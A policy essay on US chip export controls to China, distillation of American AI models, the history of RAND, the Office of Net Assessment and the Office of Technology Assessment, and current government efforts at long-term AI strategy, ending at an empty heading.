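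The argument that losing Chinese sales would force Nvidia to cut research is weak at the company's present size. In the year to January 2025 the company earned $17 billion of its $130 billion in revenue from China. It spent $13 billion on research, made $73 billion in profit and used $34 billion to buy back its own shares. It could have lost every Chinese sale without cutting research. The following year it sold few H20s after April, and its revenue still grew by 65%.

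The argument about dependence is better, but it works only if China is willing to stay dependent. China was subsidising its own chip industry years before the 2022 rules, and its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them. By January 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was rejecting the H200 too (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

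Huawei has struggled to make enough AI chips to meet demand. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output was about 5% of Nvidia's in total computing power, and would fall to 2% by 2027 as Nvidia grew faster. Both men had reasons to think the controls were working. Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China. Greg Allen, co-author of the 2017 Belfer study, reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processor dies that went to Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies.

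### A rival's scarcest input

Opponents of chip sales to China say the country has engineers, electricity and data but lacks advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for his company than money. The size of possible H200 sales supports the opponents' argument. The January rule would let Nvidia sell 500,000 H200s to China if it had delivered a million to American customers. Those 500,000 chips would have about as much processing power as the 600,000 of its best chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in all of 2026.

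The gap between Chinese and American models is harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Critics conclude that the controls delay Chinese developers only slightly, but comparing the best models doesn't show how many experiments a developer can run at once or how many users it can serve. A developer with few chips can often concentrate them on one good model, but will then struggle to run many experiments at once or serve hundreds of millions of users. The gap would also have been different without the controls, and nobody can measure by how much.

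For now, these figures support withholding the strongest chips. The case for selling is better for older chips that Chinese factories can nearly match in quality and quantity, because refusing those sales costs Nvidia money and deprives China of little. The H200 was not such a chip in January 2026, when Huawei could not make anything as good in large numbers.

### Does a share of sales weaken restraint?

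At $30,000 each, 500,000 H200s would bring in $15 billion, and the government's 25% would be $3.75 billion, about twenty times BIS's annual budget. An official who refused such a sale on security grounds would now cost the Treasury money as well as Nvidia. Britain took no percentage when Rolls-Royce sold its Nene engines to the Soviet Union. The US arrangement also makes it harder to persuade the Dutch government that ASML should give up Chinese sales for security reasons, because Washington has allowed some American sales to China in return for a payment.

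The direct incentive is weaker than it may seem, because the sum is less than a thousandth of federal revenue and licensing officials don't keep any of it. The administration also tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026, which cost Nvidia some sales. Political interest may matter more than the money. Trump said the H200 policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, so reversing it would mean giving up a policy he had presented as a success. Huang testified that Trump telephoned him twice while Huang was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. A government this close to a company may be slow to restrain it even without a share of its sales.

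### Distillation

Chip controls do not stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer only has to open accounts with an American company, which generates the outputs on its own chips. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer was 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and cost $25 per million tokens, collecting them all would have cost about $400,000.

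On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

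If the official is right, the seven-month gap partly measures how quickly Chinese companies can copy American models, and is a weaker guide to what they could do with their own chips. The companies still need chips to train the copy and serve it to customers, so distillation weakens the controls without making them pointless. The remaining defences are mostly in the hands of the American developers, who can check customers' identities, watch for suspicious patterns of questions and limit their strongest models to selected partners, though each measure loses them some legitimate business.

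## Long-term strategic analysis before AI: RAND, the Office of Net Assessment and the Office of Technology Assessment

Selling advanced chips to China may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, or it may help them overtake American developers. The answer depends on what both countries do over the next decade, and officials who process export licences have no time to study that. During the Cold War, the US government began paying several organisations to work on long-term questions like this full time. The most famous was RAND, and Allen and Chan have proposed a sort of RAND for AI.

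| | RAND in the 1950s | Office of Net Assessment | Office of Technology Assessment | Strategic Futures Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Mostly the Air Force | Defense Department | Congress | Intelligence agencies' budget |
| Who set the questions | Air Force officers and RAND's own staff | Its director, sometimes the defense secretary | Mostly congressional committees | Mostly its own analysts |
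| Access to secrets | Air Force data and intelligence | Very broad, including American war plans | Clearances for staff who needed them | Reporting from all the intelligence agencies |
| Readers | Air Force officers, and the public for unclassified work | The defense secretary and a few others | Congress and the public | The president and the public |
| Protection | Non-profit status and one broad contract | Direct line to the secretary | Board split equally between the parties | Professional standards for analysts |

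### Where to put the bombers

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, set up Project RAND in 1946 with $10 million left over from wartime budgets. It began inside Douglas Aircraft, but rival manufacturers suspected Douglas of gaining an advantage, and in 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit with backing from the Ford Foundation. Its contract covered intercontinental warfare in very general terms. Air Force officers could ask RAND to study particular questions, but the staff could decline them or choose others. The Air Force paid for a whole programme rather than for each study, so RAND did not lose its income over one unwelcome result. RAND now studies AI as well.

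In 1950 a RAND team under Edwin Paxson compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended cheap turboprop aircraft. The Air Force wanted jets and ignored the advice.

RAND's best-known study started in the summer of 1951, when Air Force headquarters asked RAND how to choose overseas bases. The new B-47 bomber could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back without refuelling, so the Air Force planned to send it abroad at the start of a war. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, nearly turned the question down because he thought it was a dull exercise in logistics.

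There was a good case for overseas bases. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) pointed out in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that in a month, for example, bombers could fly over 2.5 times as many strikes from overseas bases as from home. But that advantage depended on the bombers surviving. If a Soviet attack destroyed 60% of them at their overseas bases, the other 40% could fly only about as many strikes as an undamaged force at home (0.4 × 2.5 = 1).

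The full study widened the question from where to build bases to how to operate the whole bomber force. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, started from four distances: from a base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet defences, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. Moving a base forward shortens the first two distances, which saves fuel and time. It also makes the base harder to supply and easier to bomb. The team compared four arrangements:

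- wartime bases near the Soviet Union, as the Air Force planned;
- wartime bases overseas but further back;
- bases in the United States, with tanker aircraft refuelling the bombers in flight;
- bases in the United States, with the bombers landing overseas only to refuel.

For each arrangement, the team estimated the cost of destroying the same targets, counting construction, tankers, supplies, and bombers lost in the air and on the ground. The Air Force's plan did badly because about 120 Soviet atomic bombs could have destroyed three-quarters or more of the B-47s at their overseas bases. Refuelling in flight avoided this danger but needed a very expensive tanker fleet. The fourth arrangement did best because a bomber that stops for a few hours is hard to hit on the ground, and a refuelling stop needs much less construction than a full base.

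General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had the work sped up in 1952. The team finished in 1953 and briefed staff throughout Air Force headquarters and at several commands, according to RAND. Late that year the Air Force decided to use its overseas bases mainly for refuelling. One later estimate put the saving in construction at more than $1 billion.

RAND probably does not deserve all the credit. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which made the danger to the bases harder to dismiss. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, was already buying tankers and disliked depending on foreign bases, so it might have made a similar change later without the study. The study's recommendations also dated quickly. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be useless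 against long-range missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning.

The printed report stated that its conclusions were not official Air Force policy, as Wohlstetter and colleagues' contract with the service required. Such a notice has some practical value, because officers can circulate an awkward finding without endorsing it.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

RAND's other important study of the decade examined whether a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or be set off by someone without authority. The question seems to have come from within RAND, not from the Air Force. Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, later recalled that American weapons had no locks until 1957 and that a single person sometimes had access to a weapon (quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*).

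No weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but Iklé and his colleagues saw that this record was not very reassuring, because the arsenal was growing so fast. By later declassified counts, the United States had accumulated about 16,000 weapon-years by the end of 1957 and added about 237,000 over the next ten years. If each weapon had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an accidental nuclear explosion, the expected number of such explosions would be about 0.16 for the first period and 2.4 for the second.

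| Period | Weapon-years | Chance of at least one accidental explosion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1957 | 16,000 | 15% |
| 1958 to 1967 | 237,000 | 91% |

A clean record up to 1957 would thus have been quite likely even if the weapons were dangerous enough to make a later explosion almost certain. (The rate is invented for the example. The real one was evidently lower, or the country was lucky.)

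Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors. These sensors block the firing circuit until they detect conditions that occur only in real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Locks guard against a rogue crew, which could take a bomb through all the conditions of a normal attack but would not know the combination.

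The Air Force adopted a rule that no one could be alone with a nuclear weapon, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe. Others had been pressing for the same changes. In 1960 members of Congress and a Los Alamos physicist had found one young sentry guarding nuclear-armed aircraft at a NATO base. Since the mid-1950s, the Army and the Sandia laboratory had also been working out what accident risks were acceptable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*. Many weapons on American bombers had no locks until the 1970s, because the Strategic Air Command worried that a lock might stop it from carrying out a real order.

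Both studies were secret at first, and the released version of Iklé's memorandum still has deletions. Secrecy gave RAND's analysts access to accident reports that university researchers would never have seen, but it kept the public out of a debate about public safety. In a 1959 follow-up on how to handle an accidental explosion, Iklé suggested that an official inquiry could help the government gain time, which was useful advice for the Air Force but perhaps less useful for people living near its bases.

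### Net assessment at the Pentagon

Andrew Marshall, an economist from RAND, brought this kind of work into the Pentagon, where he ran the Office of Net Assessment from its creation in 1973 until he retired in January 2015, aged 93. The office had about a dozen staff and spent $10 million to $20 million a year, much of it on outside researchers.

Net assessment compares a country's strengths, weaknesses and long-term trends with those of its rivals. The office was unusual because it studied both sides together. The CIA studied foreign forces and each American service studied itself, but few people had the job of combining the two. A simple comparison of NATO and the Soviet bloc might count tanks, while a net assessment would also cover how quickly each side could move its tanks to the front, how well the crews were trained, whether Poland's army would really fight, and which side the trends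 favoured over the next twenty years. The office aimed to diagnose the state of the competition and usually left others to decide how to respond.

The Office of Net Assessment's most important early judgement concerned Soviet military spending. In the early 1970s the CIA thought the Soviet Union spent about 6% of its national income on its military, the same share as the United States, from an economy about half the size. That implied Soviet leaders were supporting a larger force with half the money, and Marshall doubted that they were so efficient. If the true share was 16% to 18%, Soviet military spending would have been a third to a half higher than America's, which fitted the size of the force much better. A share that high would also have meant that the Soviet economy was under severe strain.

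Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked for the office, writes in Foreign Affairs' *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* that the CIA later raised its estimate to that range and that evidence from after the Cold War pointed to an even higher figure. The CIA also had new information on Soviet prices, so Marshall was not the only reason it revised its estimate. But he was right that the earlier estimate was too low and that the United States could therefore wait.

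Krepinevich's account of the B-1 bomber is less convincing. In 1981 the Reagan administration revived the B-1, partly because the office argued that the bomber would push the Soviet Union to spend more on air defence. American analysts later calculated that the Soviets had spent about ten times as much on air defence as the United States had on bombers. But Soviet leaders had been building air defences since the 1940s and would have faced B-52s and cruise missiles even without the B-1, so the ratio doesn't show how much the B-1 added to Soviet spending.

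The office's most disputed idea was Air-Sea Battle, a plan for a possible war with China. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) describes a "blinding campaign" by American bombers and submarines against Chinese long-range radar, followed by a larger naval assault. Critics thought Chinese leaders could mistake strikes deep inside China for the start of an attack on their nuclear weapons, and might fire those weapons before losing them. The plan also favoured the budgets of the Air Force and Navy over the Army's. Krepinevich blames rivalry between the services for obstructing it, but the worry about nuclear escalation would remain even if the services cooperated. The Pentagon folded the concept into a broader one in 2015.

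Marshall sent his findings straight to the defense secretary so that no general or assistant secretary could soften them first. This protection depended on the secretary's opinion of the Office of Net Assessment. William Cohen considered moving the office out of the Pentagon in 1997, and Chuck Hagel considered closing it in 2013. Former officials dissuaded both men, and six former defense secretaries wrote to Hagel.

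### Congress's own experts

Members of Congress had to judge the missiles, power plants and computers that federal agencies wanted to buy, but most of the experts they could ask worked for those agencies or their contractors. In 1972 a Democratic Congress passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment, and President Nixon signed it. The office's task was to give Congress ["early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts"](<>) of new technology, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020), a history for the Congressional Research Service.

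The office tried to serve both parties through its procedures:

1. A committee asked for a study. The chairman could request one on behalf of the committee's senior minority member too.
2. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, decided whether to approve it.
3. The staff formed an advisory panel of people with opposing interests, such as manufacturers, unions and environmental groups. The panel commented on the work but did not control the conclusions.
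4. Outside experts reviewed the draft.
5. The final report gave several policy options with their likely effects, and left the choice to Congress.

The fifth step made the reports useful to both conservatives and liberals, who could choose different options based on the same facts. This sometimes frustrated members who wanted to know what to do. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that about 200 people worked at the Office of Technology Assessment and that they produced nearly 750 assessments, papers and other documents.

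Some of these reports affected legislation. In 1983 the office found little scientific evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. But unions and civil-liberties groups had wanted such a law for years, so the report probably did more to support their case than to introduce a new idea.

In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, wrote a paper for the Office of Technology Assessment on President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. Pentagon officials demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office instead asked outside experts to review it, and stood by the paper when they supported Carter. Despite the office's balanced procedures, some Republicans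 remembered the episode as proof of bias.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of Congress's budget. Critics said it duplicated the work of other advisers, leaned to the left, and produced studies that often took a year or two and arrived after the vote. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, won a House vote to save a smaller version, but the final budget eliminated the office, and it closed in September 1995.

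Cost was a convenient reason to close the office, but the sum was too small to explain the decision by itself. The office had few passionate defenders, since it worked for committees and many ordinary members hardly used it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it. R Street Institute's *Bring in the Nerds* (2018) recommended doing so, although the institute generally favours limited government. Opponents of revival still cited the cost, a suspicion of ideological bias and the fear that more studies would lead to more government intervention.

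Congress has used its audit agency, the GAO, as a partial replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment. Sargent counted 16 technology assessments by the GAO from 2002 to 2019, less than one a year. The Office of Technology Assessment had averaged more than 30 publications a year, though many were shorter papers. In 2019 the GAO created a new science and technology unit and planned to increase the number of analysts from 49 to 140.

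### Was it worth the money?

If RAND's basing study saved $1 billion, the savings would have paid for the Office of Net Assessment for 50 years at $20 million a year. Strategic analysis costs little compared with the decisions it can influence, so even a small chance of improving a large decision may justify the cost. But one could use the same reasoning to justify almost any amount of bad analysis, and there is little independent evidence on how good this work was.

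Much of the praise comes from people who did the work or received money for it. Krepinevich is a former staff member. Thomas Mahnken, who defended the Office of Net Assessment when it closed, heads a think tank that had done research for it. They may well be right, and former insiders know things that others don't, but most of the office's studies are secret, so outsiders cannot check which ones failed. None of these organisations seems to have published a full list of its forecasts and their outcomes.

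The analysts also had reason to exaggerate threats, because a sponsor that buys bombers is more likely to welcome news that the enemy is strong. RAND took many of its figures on Soviet forces from Air Force intelligence, which in the late 1950s expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 American intelligence, using satellites, put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Wohlstetter's earlier argument that bases were vulnerable did not depend on the missile forecasts, but the new estimate made his later warnings of a surprise attack much less urgent. The Office of Net Assessment's finding that the Soviet military was a crushing burden on the economy is a partial counterexample, since it made the enemy look weaker in the long run.

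A worst-case study can be useful if readers don't mistake it for a prediction. In 2003 the Office of Net Assessment paid for a scenario in which a sudden change in ocean currents gave northern Europe a climate like Siberia's by 2020. The scenario was explicitly presented as an extreme case, but newspapers reported it as a Pentagon prediction.

Eliot Cohen, a political scientist quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, wrote that some of Marshall's studies went to only one or two people. That isn't a problem if one of them is the defense secretary and he acts on the study. But the study loses all its influence when those readers leave office, and no outside expert can point out its mistakes.

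Public reports have the opposite problem. Many people may read them, but they have little effect unless an official with a budget has to respond. In 2008 the intelligence agencies' *Global Trends* report described how a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic by 2025, and named China as a likely place for it to start. The United States was still short of masks and tests in 2020.

### The closures of 2025

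On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment. His memo reassigned the staff, ended the research contracts and gave his deputy 30 days to plan a new version of the office consistent with Hegseth's priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. A spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges".

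Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, made the main complaint about the office's performance. He had asked Hegseth that February whether the office was still necessary and what net assessments it had produced since 2007. One of its contractors, the academic Stefan Halper, had received about $1 million for several studies, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office lacked the documents to show that he had done all the work properly. Other critics said the office had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan for distant threats, though its staff of about a dozen had been hired to look twenty years ahead and were unlikely to help much in those wars.

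Halper had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the day after the closure, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". RSIS concluded that politics was at least part of the motive for closing the office. The timing and the post make that hard to deny, but Grassley's questions about the contracts were reasonable, and an audit could have answered them while the office stayed open.

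Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the closure "shortsighted". Mahnken said the current period looked much like the Cold War, when the office had been most useful. Krepinevich wrote that the office had already been working on seven of Hegseth's 17 top priorities, and that its method would be hard to recover once its people had scattered.

Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a smaller budget and a lower rank. In June 2026, an official record of senior positions still showed the post of director as disestablished and listed no director after James Baker, who lost the job in March 2025 (Department of Defense, 2026). A lower-ranking director could still run the office without appearing in that record. But Marshall and Baker were principal advisers who reported directly to the secretary, an arrangement meant to keep other officials from interfering with their findings.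 If their successor has to send findings through another official, that official can delay or soften anything that reflects badly on his own programmes.

The intelligence agencies lost their long-range forecasters as well. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a public report that had come out about every four years since 1997 and looked 15 to 20 years ahead. Gabbard's office, ODNI, said the draft of the 2025 edition violated professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. The government did not publish the draft, so outsiders could not judge the first charge. The second is a strange objection to a forecast, because analysts should be able to say when they expect a president's priorities to turn out badly.

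Former officials told The New York Times that the draft's discussion of climate change was a problem for an administration that supports fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports ever followed a political agenda. Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, pointed out in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions had foreseen the possibility of a global pandemic and greater migration.

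In her plan, Gabbard also told IARPA, the agency that had commissioned Allen and Chan's 2017 study, to work on near-term gaps instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. Other intelligence offices already work on near-term problems, while few had the job of looking decades ahead. Still, some long-term research turns out to be useless, and a director with a limited budget has to choose.

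More staff left the following summer, when an acting director removed about 50 people in less than a week, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. A later administration could bring *Global Trends* back, but each edition took experienced analysts months to produce and usually came out early in a president's term. A new team would therefore have to start well before the inauguration to publish while a new president's plans are easiest to change.

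## Long-term strategic analysis of AI: who pays for it and what it has produced

When Allen and Chan proposed a RAND for AI in their Belfer Center study, they recommended that the Defense Department pay for diverse, long-term work on questions such as these:

- Would the first country to build a very powerful AI system keep its lead, or would rivals soon catch up?
- Would AI help attackers more than defenders?
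- What would be the signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, was close?

No single institution does all this work, which is spread among a commission that has closed, a Pentagon committee, RAND, the British government and the AI companies. Jason Matheny, who commissioned the 2017 study, founded a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. He then served on the commission and became president of RAND in 2022.

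### The commission of 2018 to 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense act for 2019, with up to $10 million in initial funding. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The commission asked outsiders for ideas. One response, RAND's *AI for Peace* (2019), drew on President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons.

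The commission's 16-chapter *Final Report*, published in March 2021, concluded that the government was not prepared to defend the country in an age of AI. The commission wanted the Pentagon to have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025, and the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of its rivals in chips. It also proposed a new White House body to plan technology competition.

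Congress acted on some of the commission's advice. In 2022 it approved about $52 billion for the chip industry, though chipmakers and many others had also lobbied for this. It mostly ignored the advice on research. The commission wanted non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026, but the administration's request for all federal AI research that year was $2.8 billion.

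The commission's members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the technology well, but their companies stood to gain from larger government purchases of AI, so outsiders had good reason to want to see how the commission reached its advice. It held its early meetings in private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open them. When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt funded a new organisation to continue its work and hired many of its staff.

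### Has the Pentagon's committee met its deadlines?

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a bill, which the Senate sent to its armed services committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress included a similar body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in the defence act that became law on December 18. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and most other members are second-in-command of a military service or run a large part of the department.

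AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the law that requires the committee to write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, forecast how the technology will develop over several time horizons, and assess what adversaries will do with it. The committee must also study how AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it. It must publish the unclassified part of its report, whereas the Office of Net Assessment wrote most of its studies in secret.

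| Date | What the law requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | The defense secretary sets up the committee | No public confirmation |
| At least every three months | The committee meets | No public record of a meeting |
| January 31, 2027 | It reports to Congress | Not yet due |
| December 31, 2027 | It closes | – |

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the first deadline. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public evidence by June 30 that the committee existed or had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the committee may be meeting unannounced.

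Even if it is, it has no staff or budget from Congress, and meeting quarterly from April would allow only about four meetings before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues expect its busy members to be tempted to pass the work to subordinates, who could write something that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard disagreements. They think one or two persistent members of Congress could prevent this. Senator Jim Banks tried in March by asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days. In his letter, quoted by Axios (2026), he mentioned predictions that AI may soon match people at AI research.

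Hegseth himself prioritizes speed, and said in his January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The offices that would normally support the committee are also short of staff. The Pentagon unit that oversees responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department's main AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, lists only its two top officials on its website, and several other senior jobs were empty, according to a source who spoke to Vincent (2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

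In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed something closer to a RAND for AI. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon run war games about AGI, define levels of AGI, plan with the AI companies for an emergency, and keep a permanent team of analysts on China's progress. At least half the technical staff would need advanced training or equivalent experience in AI, and they would spend periods of 90 days or more at leading AI laboratories. Harrigan also wanted an assessment of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project.

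This plan covers staffing much more seriously than the 2025 law does. But it would put the analysts in the office whose main job is to get the military to use AI, so they might hesitate to report that a system was not ready. The Office of Net Assessment avoided this problem by not running any programmes.

### RAND and the British government

RAND has become one of the largest centres of AI policy research, and its work has had some influence. In 2024 it listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and set out five levels of security, the highest meant to stop theft by the most capable governments. Google DeepMind now uses these levels in its safety framework. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had helped write parts of President Biden's order on AI, including the requirement to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

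Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, first presented around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Its staff built them by combining different answers to five questions: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario, a few companies control very advanced systems whose safety is in doubt. In another, AI disappoints and investors lose interest. Officials can check whether a policy would work in all five futures, but the scenarios carry no probabilities, so officials cannot use them to decide which future deserves the most money. British officials can also draw on studies such as *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, in which Black, Eken and colleagues at RAND Europe examined the risks and opportunities of military AI.

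The *International AI Safety Report* also came out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. The British government provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities, its risks and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Leaving out recommendations helps countries that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the facts, but each country still has to work out a strategy on its own.

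| Effort | Who pays | Budget | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Congress | Up to $10 million to start | Final report, 2021 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Defense Department | None of its own | Report due January 2027 |
| RAND's AI research | Government agencies and philanthropists | More than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | Studies of model theft, biological weapons and AGI |
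| British scenarios for 2030 | British government | Part of a department's budget | Five scenarios |
| *International AI Safety Report* | British government, for the secretariat | Part of a department's budget | Editions in 2025 and 2026 |

### How a war game about AI works

In a war game, people play opposing sides and respond to one another's moves. On April 27, 2026, Army cyber leaders and companies met at the Pentagon for one, which examined cyber defence and policies that might get in its way, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. That is a fairly near-term problem. Intelligence Rising, a game developed by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, deals with the race to build transformative AI, and its facilitators published what they had learned from 43 sessions in 2024. A session goes roughly like this:

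1. Policymakers, researchers and people from industry form teams that play the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies.
2. In each round, a team divides its resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. It can also pass laws, negotiate, or act in secret, for example by stealing a rival's work.
3. The facilitators decide what happens, partly by rolling dice, and announce any crises.
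4. Play continues until a team builds AI powerful enough to transform the world or time runs out. The players then discuss why it ended as it did.

The facilitators found that races between teams were destabilising and that good endings nearly always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. This may be because every party has to comply. If four developers each independently have an 80% chance of honouring a deal, all four will honour it only about 41% of the time. Cyber security also mattered a great deal, because a team that couldn't protect its models could suddenly lose its lead.

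These findings are weak evidence about the real world. They rest on the facilitators' experience, and the designers already worried about races when they wrote the rules, so the bad outcomes of racing in the game may partly reflect their own view. The players also had no voters or shareholders to answer to. A more informative design would run the same game many times with one rule changed, such as how easily a team can check that its rivals are keeping an agreement, and compare the endings. Still, players who see a treaty fail because nobody could verify it learn to ask how a real treaty would be verified.

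### What the studies say about the 2017 questions

Analysts have studied the value of an early lead in AI more than they had in 2017, but they have not settled the question. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes two widely read works, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which argue that even a small lead could become decisive because AI will speed up AI research. If research becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed. If it becomes twice as fast, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic's models in November 2026, the same lead would equal only one year.

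Rivals may also steal or copy the leader's models. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that Schmidt co-wrote, argues that they would sabotage a project that seemed likely to give one country permanent dominance. If so, a lead could endanger the country that holds it.

Much of the work on offence and defence concerns nuclear weapons. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn of RAND asked whether AI could make an enemy's missile launchers easier to find. A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may be tempted to use them early. Davis (2019), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also studied how AI could affect deterrence.

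Pruet and colleagues apply the same worry to submarines, which are useful as a deterrent because they are hard to find. They imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the science would be where it would otherwise have been in 2130. The last of the twelve submarines that the US Navy is now building would enter service around 2040 and should retire in the 2080s. Its designers would have had to prepare for sensors about fifty years more advanced than any they expected it to face.

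The arithmetic is right, but the tenfold speed-up is an assumption. Sensors have to be built and tested at sea, and AI may speed up that work far less than the theory. AI could also help the submarines, for instance by controlling large numbers of decoys. A government would need separate estimates for detection and for hiding to know which side gains, and both estimates depend on classified data that OpenAI's staff would not normally see.

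Researchers have made the most progress on the signs that AGI is approaching. They can now measure the length of tasks AI can complete and how quickly it improves at research, and government testers track its skill at hacking. There is still no agreed level on these measures at which a government should act. Harrigan proposes that the Pentagon define such levels for its own planning, including levels for AI's ability to deceive people and improve itself.

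### How good were the forecasts?

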